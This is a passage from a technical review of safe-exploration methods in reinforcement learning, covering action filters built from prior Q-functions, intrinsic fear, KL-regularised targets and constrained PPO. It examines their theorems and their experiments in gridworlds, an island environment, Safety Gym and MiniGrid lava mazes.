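Each agent trained for 60,000 episodes, and Van Molle and colleagues averaged the results over nine random seeds. The naive agent did not converge in that time. The decoupled agent converged about as fast as the transfer agent, though with more variation between runs. It also survived for more steps per episode and so earned a higher return.

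These results are encouraging because the obstacles were in new places every episode. The survival network received an image of the grid and had to recognise obstacles wherever they appeared, whereas the table in Karimpanal and colleagues' grid experiment stores the walls of one floor plan. But the agents differed in their networks, their initial memories and their exploration (the transfer agent never took a random action), so we can't tell from the comparison which part of the method helped. Van Molle and colleagues also inferred safety from survival and returns, and did not report each agent's total number of crashes.

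### Why the two networks need not add up

Adding two Q-functions gives a correct result only if both assume the same future behaviour. Ordinary Q-learning violates this condition, since each function assumes that the agent will later do whatever is best for that function's own reward. The survival network assumes a future that avoids all penalties, while the task network assumes one that collects as much reward as possible and ignores the penalties. If no single policy can do both, the sum is too high. In general:

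$$\max_a \big[Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)\big] \;\le\; \max_a Q_1(s,a) + \max_a Q_2(s,a)$$

A small example shows how this can lead to bad decisions. An agent stands next to an exit that is worth 0.5 and ends the episode. On its other side is a puddle that costs 2 to enter, and one step beyond the puddle is a larger goal worth 1. The agent can also wait at no cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two functions give these values:

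| Action | Task value | Survival value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the exit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Enter the puddle | 0.95 | -2 | -1.05 |
| Wait | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Waiting has the highest sum because its task value is calculated as if the agent will cross the puddle on the next step, while its survival value is calculated as if the agent never will. The values are the same on the next step, so the agent waits again. It earns nothing, although it could have earned 0.5.

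Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this design for agents made up of several subagents, each with its own reward. A central arbitrator adds up their Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars found that the overall policy is optimal if each subagent learns with Sarsa, but not if each uses Q-learning. Sarsa is a variant of Q-learning that updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next, so all the subagents learn about the same behaviour.

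*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* reports a similar failure in a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. An agent that trained a separate Q-function for each type of reward reached the cell directly below the treasure, then kept walking into the wall until the episode ended. Its Q-function for gold predicted that it could still collect gold if it stayed in the game, so the agent estimated a lower return for taking the treasure, which ends the episode.

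Their solution is to choose the next action jointly. The agent first finds the action $a^+$ with the highest *sum* in the next state, then uses that same action to update every component *c*:

$$y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+;\theta^-), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, in the tabular case, the components converge to the correct values and the agent converges to an optimal policy. Their DQN version learned the best route in the grid, where maximising each component separately failed.

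However, the joint update makes the survival function depend on the policy for the first task, since the function now predicts the penalties that this policy will incur. These predictions can become wrong when the task changes. Maximising the two functions separately keeps the survival function valid for a new task, but it may not combine correctly with the task function.

In Van Molle and colleagues' grid, this conflict hardly arises. After a crash, the episode ends and the agent can collect no more items, so the best collecting policy avoids crashes anyway. The survival function then predicts a future that the task policy can follow. Using the prior only as a filter avoids the problem in any environment, because the agent never adds the two functions together.

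### Actions the agent never tries

The network learns only from actions the agent has taken. If a filter always rejects an action, the replay memory contains no example of it, and the network never receives a direct correction to its estimate of that action's value.

In Karimpanal and colleagues' grid, the best action in a cell 20 steps from the goal is worth -0.87. If the filter blocks every attempt to move from that cell into the wall, the table entry for that move stays at its initial value of 0, which makes it the highest entry in the cell. The agent doesn't hit the wall while the filter is in place, but it will once somebody removes the filter.

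The error also affects other cells while the filter is still on. The learning target for a step into this cell uses the highest value there, so it is -0.1 + 0.95 × 0 = -0.1, when it should be about -0.92. Repeated updates pass this overestimate on to cells further away, which can make a poor route look attractive.

Whether the estimate is too high depends on the rewards. In a lava maze where the only reward is at the goal, an initial value of 0 is correct for a step into lava that ends the episode. But in a neural network, training on other actions changes that value. If the network then gives an untried step into lava roughly the same value as a step onto nearby floor, it overestimates the step into lava. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) explains that an agent with no unsafe transitions in its data can't learn from that data that unsafe actions are worse.

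Karimpanal and colleagues keep ρ slightly below 1 so that the agent can still visit every state-action pair, which Q-learning needs in order to converge. This works, but the agent has accidents while correcting its estimates. Suppose the filter covers all proposed actions and the agent keeps proposing to move into the wall in the example because that action has the highest entry. If one proposal in 20 gets through and the learning rate is 0.05, pushing the entry below -0.87 takes about 18 collisions, or about 360 proposals. If the filter covers only random actions, the agent can hit the wall as soon as it acts greedily. This corrects the estimate sooner but causes the collisions that the filter was supposed to prevent.

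A DQN can forget what it has learned, so it also needs a continuing supply of examples of unsafe actions. Once the agent no longer prefers the unsafe action, it will try it again only through random exploration. With four actions, an epsilon of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.95, that happens on 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.05 of visits, or once in 800. Even if the agent spent every step next to the same patch of water, the island experiment's memory of 2,000 transitions would contain only two or three steps into the water on average.

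The easiest solution is to keep the filter on permanently and apply it to the learning target as well. The agent then takes the maximum only over the actions that pass the filter in the next state, a set written here as $\mathcal{A}_P(s')$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_P(s')} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The value of an untried action can no longer spread to other states. Karimpanal and colleagues discuss Zahavy and colleagues' earlier action elimination method, which also performs Q-learning on a reduced set of actions. But an agent trained this way never learns to act safely without the filter, and if the filter mistakenly blocks a harmless action, the agent never learns of the error.

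### A penalty for approaching danger

Another remedy is to put a warning into the learning target, so that the network itself learns to avoid the hazard. Lipton and colleagues did this with a method called intrinsic fear, which they designed to stop a DQN from forgetting its past catastrophes. A second network, the fear model *F*, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, the fear radius. The agent subtracts this estimate, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from the usual target:

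$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - \lambda F(s')$$

(Their printed formula leaves out the discount factor.) If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is simply *r* - λ.

The fear model learns from two memories of its own. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent puts its last few states (the fear radius sets how many) into a danger memory and the earlier states into a safe memory. Half of each training batch comes from each memory, however rare dangerous states have become. Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent can keep every dangerous state, so a long run of safe behaviour can't push them out.

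The penalty changes the task, which could lead to a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy for the original task is in the danger zone with a probability of at most *p*, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λ*p* in average reward. With a fear factor λ of 0.5 and a *p* of 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. The result assumes that the best policy rarely goes near danger, so it is of little use if the only route to the goal runs along a cliff.

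A second result is that the expected loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Planning over a shorter horizon can reduce this loss further, though it also has a drawback.

In the experiments, when the fear radius was too small, the fear model reacted only once a catastrophe was unavoidable, and the penalty did not seem to help. A larger radius let the agent learn about the danger from a safe distance. Training was also more stable when the fear factor rose gradually from zero.

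With these settings, the agent learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely in the toy environments where a plain DQN kept failing. In the Atari games, losing a life counted as a catastrophe. The agent earned more reward in *Seaquest* and *Asteroids*, and it also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*. The largest improvement was in *Freeway*.

Intrinsic fear only partly solves the problem of untried actions. The penalty applies to stored transitions, and an action that the filter always rejects never produces one. The agent can still learn from transitions that bring it close to the hazard. But the fear model needs examples of catastrophes in its danger memory, which starts empty in Lipton and colleagues' algorithm. Failures recorded during source tasks could fill it in advance.

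$Q_P$ offers a more direct option because it can rate actions that the agent doesn't execute. Whenever the filter rejects a proposal, the agent could train the value of the rejected action towards the value of the best permitted one minus a fixed penalty. It would then learn to value the rejected action below a permitted one without having an accident. But it would also learn to avoid any harmless action that the filter rejects by mistake. SQRL uses a similar penalty on risky proposals, but Karimpanal and colleagues did not combine their prior with one.

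### Staying close to safe behaviour

Lim and colleagues aim for a stricter standard, in which the agent never visits unsafe states during training. The agent learns only from data collected by a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set of states, or from a dataset of safe transitions. The behaviour policy can be mediocre, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to find a better policy.

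This gives the agent no examples of unsafe actions, so the learning target has to prevent their values from rising unchecked. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum in the target with a compromise between high value and closeness to the behaviour policy:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a';\theta^-) - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}_b\big)\Big\}$$

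$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ is the weight on this distance. $\tilde{\pi}_b$ is a smoothed copy of the behaviour policy that gives every action at least a small probability, because the divergence would otherwise be undefined. The agent uses this copy only in calculations and never acts on it. The maximum has an exact solution:

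$$y = r + \gamma\,\tau \ln \sum_{a'} \tilde{\pi}_b(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a';\theta^-)/\tau}$$

For example, suppose the next state has two actions. The safe action has a probability of 99% under the smoothed behaviour policy and a value of 0.5. The unsafe action has a probability of 1% and a value of 1, but only because the agent has never tried it. An ordinary DQN would use the higher value, 1, in its target. With τ at 0.5, the new formula gives about 0.51, so the false value has almost no influence.

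The learned policy chooses actions in proportion to $\tilde{\pi}_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. In the example, it would take the unsafe action about 3% of the time. With τ at 0.1, the probability rises to 60%. The unsafe action becomes more likely than the safe one once its value is higher by more than τ × ln 99, or about 4.6 τ, so the method protects the agent only from moderate overestimates. Raising τ gives more protection but also keeps the policy closer to the behaviour policy, even where departing from it would be better.

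Lim and colleagues first tested the method on a 4-by-4 Frozen Lake grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and no penalty for falling into a hole. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning on data from the same behaviour policy, over five random seeds. Both outperformed the behaviour policy, but the new method converged faster and varied less between runs. Ordinary Q-learning gave states near the holes higher and more uniform values than the new method did.

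The second test was Cart-Pole, where an episode lasts up to 500 steps and ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. Lim and colleagues counted any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. They trained the behaviour policy to imitate a conventional controller and added some randomness. When the agent could only push left or right, the new method consistently reached the best possible performance. Most of the alternatives, which included a DQN and three methods for learning from fixed datasets, failed or were unstable. Among policies that scored close to the maximum of 500, those trained with the new method had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost all settings.

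The method did less well in two more restricted settings with continuous actions, where its policies were overly cautious and earned low returns. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. Some of the other methods benefited from extrapolating beyond the data, which the new target discourages.

The tests also relied on a lot of prior knowledge. In one version of Frozen Lake, a hand-written behaviour policy ruled out moves into holes and favoured the best routes, and the Cart-Pole controller could already balance the pole. Safety during training depends entirely on the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues assume this policy is safe but concede that, in practice, it can have a small chance of visiting unsafe states.

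Without a safe policy, someone who has a $Q_P$ could build a substitute from the action filter by giving equal probability to every action that passes. Suppose two of four actions pass and the smoothing spreads 5% of the probability evenly over all four. Each permitted action then has a probability of 48.75%, and each rejected one 1.25%. The learned policy would favor a rejected action over a permitted one only if its estimated value were higher by more than about 3.7 τ. This combination is untested, and the filter's errors would carry over into the target, so the agent could still have accidents.

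### Continuous actions

The filter as described requires a list of actions, but many robots have controls that can take any value within a range. For their Safety Gym experiment, Karimpanal and colleagues drew 100 random candidate actions from the permitted range and filtered those. The agent learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions in which one network, the actor, proposes an action and another, the critic, estimates its Q-value. The rest of the filter stayed the same, except that the agent estimated the mean used for comparison from the candidates.

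A hundred candidates are plenty for a robot with two controls. If an action is safe only when each control is in one particular half of its range, a quarter of all actions are safe, and the chance that all 100 candidates are unsafe is negligible. For a robot with six joints and the same condition on each, only one action in 64 is safe, and all 100 candidates would be unsafe about 21% of the time. The mean rule would still pass at least one of them, because it only compares the candidates with one another.

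The rule can also be too lenient when safety varies gradually. If $Q_P$ rises evenly from -1 at one end of the steering range to 0 at the other, about half the candidates pass, including some with values near -0.5.

The candidates come from the whole range with equal probability, whatever the actor proposed. A slight turn that the filter rejects may therefore become a sharp turn in the opposite direction. SQRL reduces this problem by drawing its candidates from the agent's own policy. One could also choose the permitted candidate closest to the rejected proposal. Lim and colleagues' method also samples actions when they are continuous, but it draws them from the smoothed behaviour policy and uses them to approximate the sum in the learning target.

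In Safety Gym, Karimpanal and colleagues also applied the filter less often as training went on. The probability of applying it was proportional to a factor that started at 1 and shrank by 5% after every episode, halving about every 14 episodes. The factor's values over the 1,000 training episodes add up to 20, so even if the filter checked every step at first, it would check only about 2% of all steps.

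After the first 50 episodes or so, the agent therefore acts almost entirely on what its own networks have learned. Overvalued actions are a particular concern here because DDPG trains the actor to output the action with the highest critic value. If the critic overvalues an action that the filter had kept out of the replay memory, training will push the actor towards that action just as the filter stops screening actions.

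## How much the bias reduces unsafe exploration

The number of accidents the action filter prevents depends mainly on how many of the unsafe actions the prior Q-function recognises. Karimpanal and colleagues derived a formula for this relationship, then tested their method in the grid with walls, on the island and in Safety Gym. They published the experimental results as curves and printed no accident totals, so the only exact figures for the reduction come from the formula. (The worked examples below are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

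### The theorem

In a state with $|A|$ actions, of which $U$ are unsafe, an epsilon-greedy agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and a share $U/|A|$ of its random actions are unsafe. The chance of an unsafe exploratory action is therefore $\varepsilon U/|A|$.

With the filter, this chance depends on what Karimpanal and colleagues call the correctness of the prior:

$$C = 1 - \frac{n_{FN}}{n_I - n_{FP} + n_{FN}}$$

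Here $n_I$ is the number of actions the prior flags as unsafe, $n_{FP}$ is the number of false positives among them, and $n_{FN}$ is the number of false negatives. Then $n_I - n_{FP}$ is the number of unsafe actions the prior correctly flags, and adding $n_{FN}$ gives the total number of unsafe actions. So *C* is the share of unsafe actions that the prior flags. If there are 100 unsafe actions and the prior misses 10, *C* is 0.9, regardless of how many safe actions it also flags.

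The proof assumes that the filter, which applies with probability ρ, removes *U* actions and picks at random from the other $|A| - U$. The chosen action can still be unsafe because the prior misses a share $1 - C$ of the unsafe ones. On the remaining steps, the agent explores as usual. Together, the two cases give:

$$p_{\text{filter}} = \rho\,\frac{\varepsilon U(1-C)}{|A|-U} + (1-\rho)\,\frac{\varepsilon U}{|A|}$$

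Dividing by $\varepsilon U/|A|$ gives the ratio of unsafe exploratory actions with the filter to those without it:

$$\frac{p_{\text{filter}}}{p_{\varepsilon\text{-greedy}}} = 1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U}$$

Epsilon cancels out, so the proportional reduction is the same early and late in training.

Suppose one of four actions is unsafe, the prior catches 90% of unsafe actions, and ρ is 0.95, the value in the experiments. The ratio is then 1 - 0.95 × (3.6 - 1)/3, or about 0.177, which means 82% fewer unsafe exploratory actions. Of the 0.177, the prior's misses account for 0.127 and the 5% of steps without the filter account for 0.05. A perfect prior would remove only the first part, so the lowest possible ratio at this ρ is 0.05.

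The formula also implies that the filter does harm if *C* is below $U/|A|$. If one of four actions is unsafe, the prior must catch more than 25% of unsafe actions to help. In a corridor with a wall on either side, two of the four actions are unsafe, so it must catch more than half.

### Missed actions stay available

The proof has the wrong count of actions remaining after filtering. An unsafe action that the prior misses is still available, so the filter removes fewer than *U* actions unless it also flags some safe ones. If the prior misses the only unsafe action and flags nothing else, all four actions remain, and a random choice is unsafe with probability 1/4, not 1/3. With this correction, the ratio in the example is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145.

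More generally, if the prior misses *m* unsafe actions in a state and wrongly flags *f* safe ones, the filter picks an unsafe action with probability:

$$\frac{m}{|A| - U - f + m}$$

This matches the theorem when *f* equals *m*, that is, when the prior flags the right number of actions but sometimes the wrong ones. In that case, the bias does harm if the prior catches fewer unsafe actions than random guessing would. Flagging *U* actions at random catches a share $U/|A|$ of the unsafe ones on average.

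Without false positives, however, the filter can't increase the risk, since it removes only unsafe actions. A prior that flags nothing has a *C* of 0 and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but the theorem wrongly predicts 32% more unsafe actions in the example with four moves.

### False positives can increase the risk

If the prior misses an unsafe action in a state, each safe action it wrongly flags there makes the filter more likely to choose the unsafe one as a replacement. False positives can therefore increase unsafe exploration, although Karimpanal and colleagues write that they simply slow down learning and that only false negatives affect the probability of encountering unsafe actions. Their claim is true in states where the prior catches every unsafe action, because the filter then has no unsafe action to choose.

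The table shows this when one of four actions is unsafe. The last column assumes that ρ is 0.95 and that the prior misses the unsafe action in 10% of states, always with the stated number of false positives.

| Safe actions flagged where the unsafe one is missed | Chance that the filter picks the unsafe action there | Ratio to epsilon-greedy over all states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.177 |
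| 2 | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 |

With two false positives, the filter doubles the chance of an unsafe choice in that state. Averaged over all states, the filter still helps, because the prior catches the unsafe action in the other 90% of states. In any one state, the filter raises the risk if it rejects a larger share of the safe actions than of the unsafe ones.

The mean rule makes such cases more likely because it can reject a move over a small difference in value. Suppose a patch of water appears after the agent has learned the source tasks, so stepping into it has a value of 0 in the prior Q-function, the same as stepping onto ordinary floor. If two of the other three moves have a value of -0.1 and the third has a value of 0, the mean is -0.05. The filter rejects the two harmless moves below the mean and leaves a choice between the water and one safe move.

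Besides slowing learning, false positives can keep an agent from ever trying some of the safe actions it needs, as Doan and colleagues found in mazes.

### What the theorem leaves out

In their theorem, Karimpanal and colleagues define an action as unsafe if the *fully trained* prior values it below the mean for its state. A fully trained prior therefore has a correctness of 1 even if it misses half the walls in the building. The theorem describes how close a partly trained prior is to its final form, and that closeness is only loosely related to accidents.

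The algebra also works if "unsafe" means a real hazard, but measuring *C* then requires knowing where the hazards are. This would be easy in the grid, because every wall is on the map. One could count the share of wall collisions that the prior flags, calculate the expected reduction, and compare it with the collisions in the experiment. Karimpanal and colleagues did not report this comparison, or a value of *C* for any of the three environments. *C* cannot be calculated from their map of flagged actions, because it also depends on the collisions that the test missed.

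A single value of *C* also doesn't show where the misses are. If the prior catches every wall in nine tenths of the building and none in the rest, *C* is about 0.9, but an agent whose new goal is in the unprotected part gets much less help than the formula predicts. Misses can easily cluster like this because the undesirability test can fail in a whole band of cells around a source goal.

The theorem covers only random exploratory actions, which probably make up little more than a tenth of the agent's steps on the island. If the network stops assigning low values to entering water and starts to rate it above the alternatives, the formula does not cover the resulting accidents, even when the filter would have blocked them.

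### Fewer collisions in the grid

In the grid, the agent used the prior from its four source tasks while it learned to reach a fifth goal. It trained for 2,000 episodes of up to 500 steps and started each episode in a random cell. Karimpanal and colleagues ran ten trials and plotted the average return per episode and the cumulative number of collisions.

The prior was added to existing learning algorithms, which were each tested with and without it. The algorithms were ordinary Q-learning and policy reuse, Fernández and Veloso's method, in which the agent sometimes follows policies from earlier tasks. With both algorithms, the agent had fewer collisions and higher returns when it used the prior.

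These paired comparisons are the strongest evidence for the method. The agent that reuses policies already benefits from the source tasks, so its further improvement with the prior suggests that the prior contains useful information that the old policies do not. Both agents with the prior also outperformed OPS-TL, Li and Zhang's method for selecting the most helpful source policy while the agent learns.

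The two measures overlap, however, because each collision also lowers the return by 1. Suppose one in four random moves hits a wall. An agent that wanders without finding the goal then earns -0.325 per step on average, for a discounted return of about -6.5. If it wanders the same way but never hits a wall, its return is -2. The best possible return from a cell 20 steps from the goal is -0.87. In this example, avoiding walls closes about 80% of the gap between random behaviour and the best policy, even though the agent has learned nothing about the route to the goal.

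The higher returns at the start of training therefore largely reflect the lower number of collisions. Karimpanal and colleagues also attribute the better start to fewer unsafe exploratory actions. Showing that the prior also helps the agent find the goal sooner would require a measure that ignores collisions, such as the number of steps to the goal.

The curves don't include collisions on the four source tasks. If someone sets up those tasks only to obtain a prior, their collisions should count toward the total.

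### A safe start that barely improves

The grid experiment also included PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning). *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) introduced this method for tasks where a safe but mediocre policy already exists. PI-SRL starts by imitating that policy, then looks for improvements close to it.

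The agent stores cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and the state's estimated value. In a new state, it finds the nearest stored state. If the distance is below a threshold, the new state counts as known, and the agent repeats the stored action with a little random noise. Otherwise, the state counts as unknown, and the agent follows the baseline policy to return to known states.

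The amount of noise determines how much risk the agent takes. Without noise, the agent stays as safe as the baseline but never improves on it. A little noise lets it find improvements close to the baseline, while a lot of noise leads to more discoveries and more accidents. García and Fernández tested the method on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated business.

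In the grid, PI-SRL started marginally better than the agents with the prior, but its returns barely improved over the 2,000 episodes. Karimpanal and colleagues conclude that its policy was very conservative, which is consistent with how the method works. An agent that already avoids walls starts with a decent return, but reaching a goal in another room may require a completely different route, which the agent is unlikely to find by making small changes to the old one.

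The comparison may also put PI-SRL at a disadvantage. García and Fernández designed it for continuous actions, which a small amount of noise changes only slightly, for example by turning a steering wheel a little further. The grid has only four moves, so a move cannot be changed slightly. Karimpanal and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the noise or which baseline policy they used.

They also criticise how the method measures distance. In the grid, for example, two cells on opposite sides of a thin wall can be close together on the map even if the agent has to walk through several rooms to get between them. The best action in one cell may then be useless in the other.

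Wendl and colleagues proved that their method can still improve after a conservative start. But like PI-SRL, it needs a cautious policy before training begins.

### Fewer steps into the water

The method was tested with deep Q-networks on the island environment, which Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 to study safe exploration. A robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island to reach a goal, and the episode ends if it enters the water. The robot can observe its distance to the nearest water and is meant to keep that distance above zero throughout training.

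Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms there for a million steps: Rainbow, an extended version of the DQN, and A2C, which trains a policy network directly. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times during training. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance measurement.

Karimpanal and colleagues first trained DQNs on four source tasks with randomly placed goals. They then trained a new DQN on another goal while the prior filtered its actions, and compared it with a plain DQN, A2C and a version of the DQN that learns with Sarsa. They averaged the results over 15 trials. Training lasted at most 200,000 steps, so their counts are not directly comparable with those of Leike and colleagues.

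On the island, the agent with the prior entered the water less often than the others and learned the task better. The plain DQN is the most informative comparison because it is the most similar to that agent. But unlike in the grid, none of the competing methods used the source tasks. A DQN that started with the network from an earlier task might also have entered the water less often, because it would already have learned something about where the water is. The experiment therefore supports reusing earlier tasks but doesn't show that undesirability scores and pseudo-rewards are the best way to do so.

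The count of steps into the water may understate how much the prior protects the agent on each step. Suppose the agent acts at random next to the shore, where one of the four moves leads into the water. Without a filter, it has a 25% chance of falling in on each step. A perfect prior with ρ at 0.95 reduces this twentyfold, to 1.25%. But if each episode would otherwise include 50 such steps, the number of falls per episode drops only by about half, since the agent without the filter falls in almost every episode and the agent with it falls in about 47% of them. The reduction per episode is smaller because a fall ends the episode, so an agent can fall at most once, and because the safer agent spends more time near the water.

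The same example shows that the method cannot meet the standard intended for the island early in training, however good the prior is. Raising ρ to 1 would remove the remaining risk from unfiltered steps, but the method would no longer be guaranteed to converge.

All the tasks also used the same island and changed only the goal position, so a network can do well by memorising where the water is. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a harder variant of the *Safety Gridworlds* island. It has four versions that differ in their start and goal positions and in the location of the water, so a prior that had memorised one coastline would not be enough.

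### Twelve hazards in Safety Gym

In the third experiment, which was closer to robotics, Karimpanal and colleagues used the simplest robot in Safety Gym, Point. It has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards, and its task was to drive to a goal while avoiding hazards. They used 12 hazards, which made the environment more dangerous than the standard version.

They trained DDPG agents on three source tasks, then trained another on the target task with the prior as a filter. They compared it with DDPG alone, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm that trains a policy network in small updates, and PPO-Lagrangian adds a safety constraint. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

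Karimpanal and colleagues report that the prior improved both learning and safety. PPO-Lagrangian was much safer still, but it earned poor returns.

The DDPG result is the weakest of the three, partly because it rests on only three trials per method. If the two methods were equally safe, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs with the prior had fewer collisions than all three runs of DDPG alone. The grid and island experiments, with 10 and 15 trials, are less vulnerable to this problem.

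It is also unclear what Karimpanal and colleagues counted as the "obstacle collisions" they plot. Ray and colleagues describe the hazards as circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, and by default the environment adds a cost of 1 for every step the robot spends inside one. A collision could therefore mean an entry into a hazard or a step spent inside it, and counting steps would make a robot that crosses a hazard slowly look much worse.

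The filter also faded quickly, and after 90 episodes the agent applied it at only about 1% of the initial rate. If an unfiltered agent's collisions were spread evenly over training, even a perfect filter could directly block only about 2% of them. The reduction could be larger only if collisions were concentrated in the early episodes or if the filter indirectly affected what the agent learned.

An indirect effect is plausible, since an agent that drives more safely in its first episodes fills its replay memory with different data and may settle into a different policy. If so, the theorem can't explain the result, because it describes only the direct blocking of exploratory actions. Repeating the experiment with random actions instead of filtered ones for the first 90 episodes would help show whether the prior's knowledge of the hazards was responsible.

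Such knowledge would also require a penalty for hazards in the source tasks, and Karimpanal and colleagues do not mention one.

### The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian receives the hazard cost directly. To keep the expected cost per episode, $J_c$, below the limit *d*, it subtracts a penalty with an adjustable weight λ from the expected reward, $J_r$:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

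Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. λ grows while the cost is above the limit, giving safety more weight relative to the task, and shrinks once the cost is below it. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows the robot to be in an unsafe situation 2.5% of the time.

Their own experiments show the same trade-off that Karimpanal and colleagues observed. The table gives their averages for the Point robot over six environments with hazards or other unsafe elements, with three runs in each. All figures are relative to unconstrained PPO. The cost rate covers all of training, while the return and the excess cost (the cost above the limit) are measured at the end.

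| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is a related algorithm that also limits the size of each policy update. With the same kind of constraint, it was as safe as PPO-Lagrangian and achieved a considerably higher return. CPO matched PPO's return at about half the cost rate, but it exceeded the cost limit.

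Karimpanal and colleagues compared their method with the constrained algorithm that earned the lowest return in these environments. Their result shows that the prior can lead to higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian, but not that it outperforms constrained methods in general. Ray and colleagues trained their Point agents for ten million steps, ten times as many as Karimpanal and colleagues used, and included tasks other than driving to a goal, so their figures cannot show how TRPO-Lagrangian or CPO would have done with 12 hazards.

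Karimpanal and colleagues point out that PPO-Lagrangian has access to a function that reports constraint violations, while their method does not. Their method therefore needs less safety information during the target task, even if the source tasks had to penalise the hazards earlier.

The better method also depends on how much a violation matters. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the safety limit below every agent that keeps to it, whatever their returns. Karimpanal and colleagues set no limit for their method, so we can't tell from their results whether it would meet one.

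Ray and colleagues note that standard model-free methods without a replay memory, such as PPO-Lagrangian, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A prior from earlier tasks can steer the agent away from unsafe actions before its first accident on the new task.

Karimpanal and colleagues describe source tasks only for their own method, so PPO-Lagrangian apparently had to learn about the hazards from scratch. A fairer comparison would let both methods learn from earlier tasks. Ray and colleagues propose a suitable test, in which an agent trains with a safety constraint and then moves to an environment with the same safety requirements but a different task. The test measures whether the agent still satisfies the constraint or forgets what it learned.

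## When the bias keeps the agent from completing the task

PPO-Lagrangian acted safely in Safety Gym but earned poor returns. An action filter can produce a more extreme version of this result. Doan and colleagues tested one such method, by Karimpanal and colleagues, in mazes with lava. The agent with the prior had the fewest violations of all the agents they compared, but it stayed near its starting cell, never reached the goal, and earned a return of zero.

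### Lava mazes with a single reward

The mazes come from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. Its documentation for these mazes, Farama Foundation's *Crossing*, describes a room with a green goal square in the corner opposite the agent. Streams of lava run across the room, each with one safe crossing point.

Doan and colleagues used three of these maps. They compared five DQN agents using three random seeds, and set the bias probability ρ to 0.95, the value Karimpanal and colleagues had used.

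The agent gets a reward only at the goal. For a closely related lava map, the Farama Foundation gives the reward as 1 - 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for success and 0 for failure. Under this formula, an agent that falls into lava on its third step and an agent that turns in circles until time runs out both earn 0, so we can't tell them apart by return alone.

### Turning on the spot

Doan and colleagues attribute the zero return to false positives. The network that computes $Q_P$ almost never gives several actions exactly the same value, so the mean rule rejects at least one of them even in the middle of an open floor, where nothing is dangerous.

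In MiniGrid, losing one action can be enough to stop the agent. The three useful actions are to turn left, turn right and move forward, and only the last changes the agent's position. An agent that acts at random moves forward on 33% of its steps. If the filter rejects "forward", the agent can take it only on the 5% of steps when the filter is off, and then only a third of the time, which is 1.7% of steps. (This is own arithmetic, as are the other worked figures below unless a source is named.)

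Suppose the room has 7 by 7 free cells and an episode lasts 300 steps. Reaching the opposite corner takes at least 12 forward moves. If the filter rejected "forward" everywhere, a randomly exploring agent would make about 5 forward moves per episode instead of 100. It would have a 0.5% chance of making 12 or more, and those moves would also have to go in the right directions.

The filter can keep the agent from completing the task even if it rejects "forward" in only some states. If the three values differ only through random errors, "forward" is below the mean in about half of all states. These errors do not average out, because the network gives the same output whenever the agent returns to the same state. The agent can walk around a false positive on open floor, but each lava stream has only one crossing point, so a false positive there can block the whole route.

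The bias was less of an obstacle in Karimpanal and colleagues' test environments. In their grid and on the island, each action is a move in one of four directions, so an agent that loses one or two of them can still move. The grid experiment also stored the prior in a table. If the table starts at zero and every harmless action gets a pseudo-reward of zero, the action values on open floor stay exactly equal, and the filter has no basis for rejecting any action there.

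The sparse reward makes the problem worse. In the grid, a penalty for each step pushes the agent towards actions it hasn't tried, but the lava mazes have no such penalty. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward in its replay memory is 0, so it has no information about which way to go. It has to find the goal by random exploration, which the filter restricts.

### What the low violation count means

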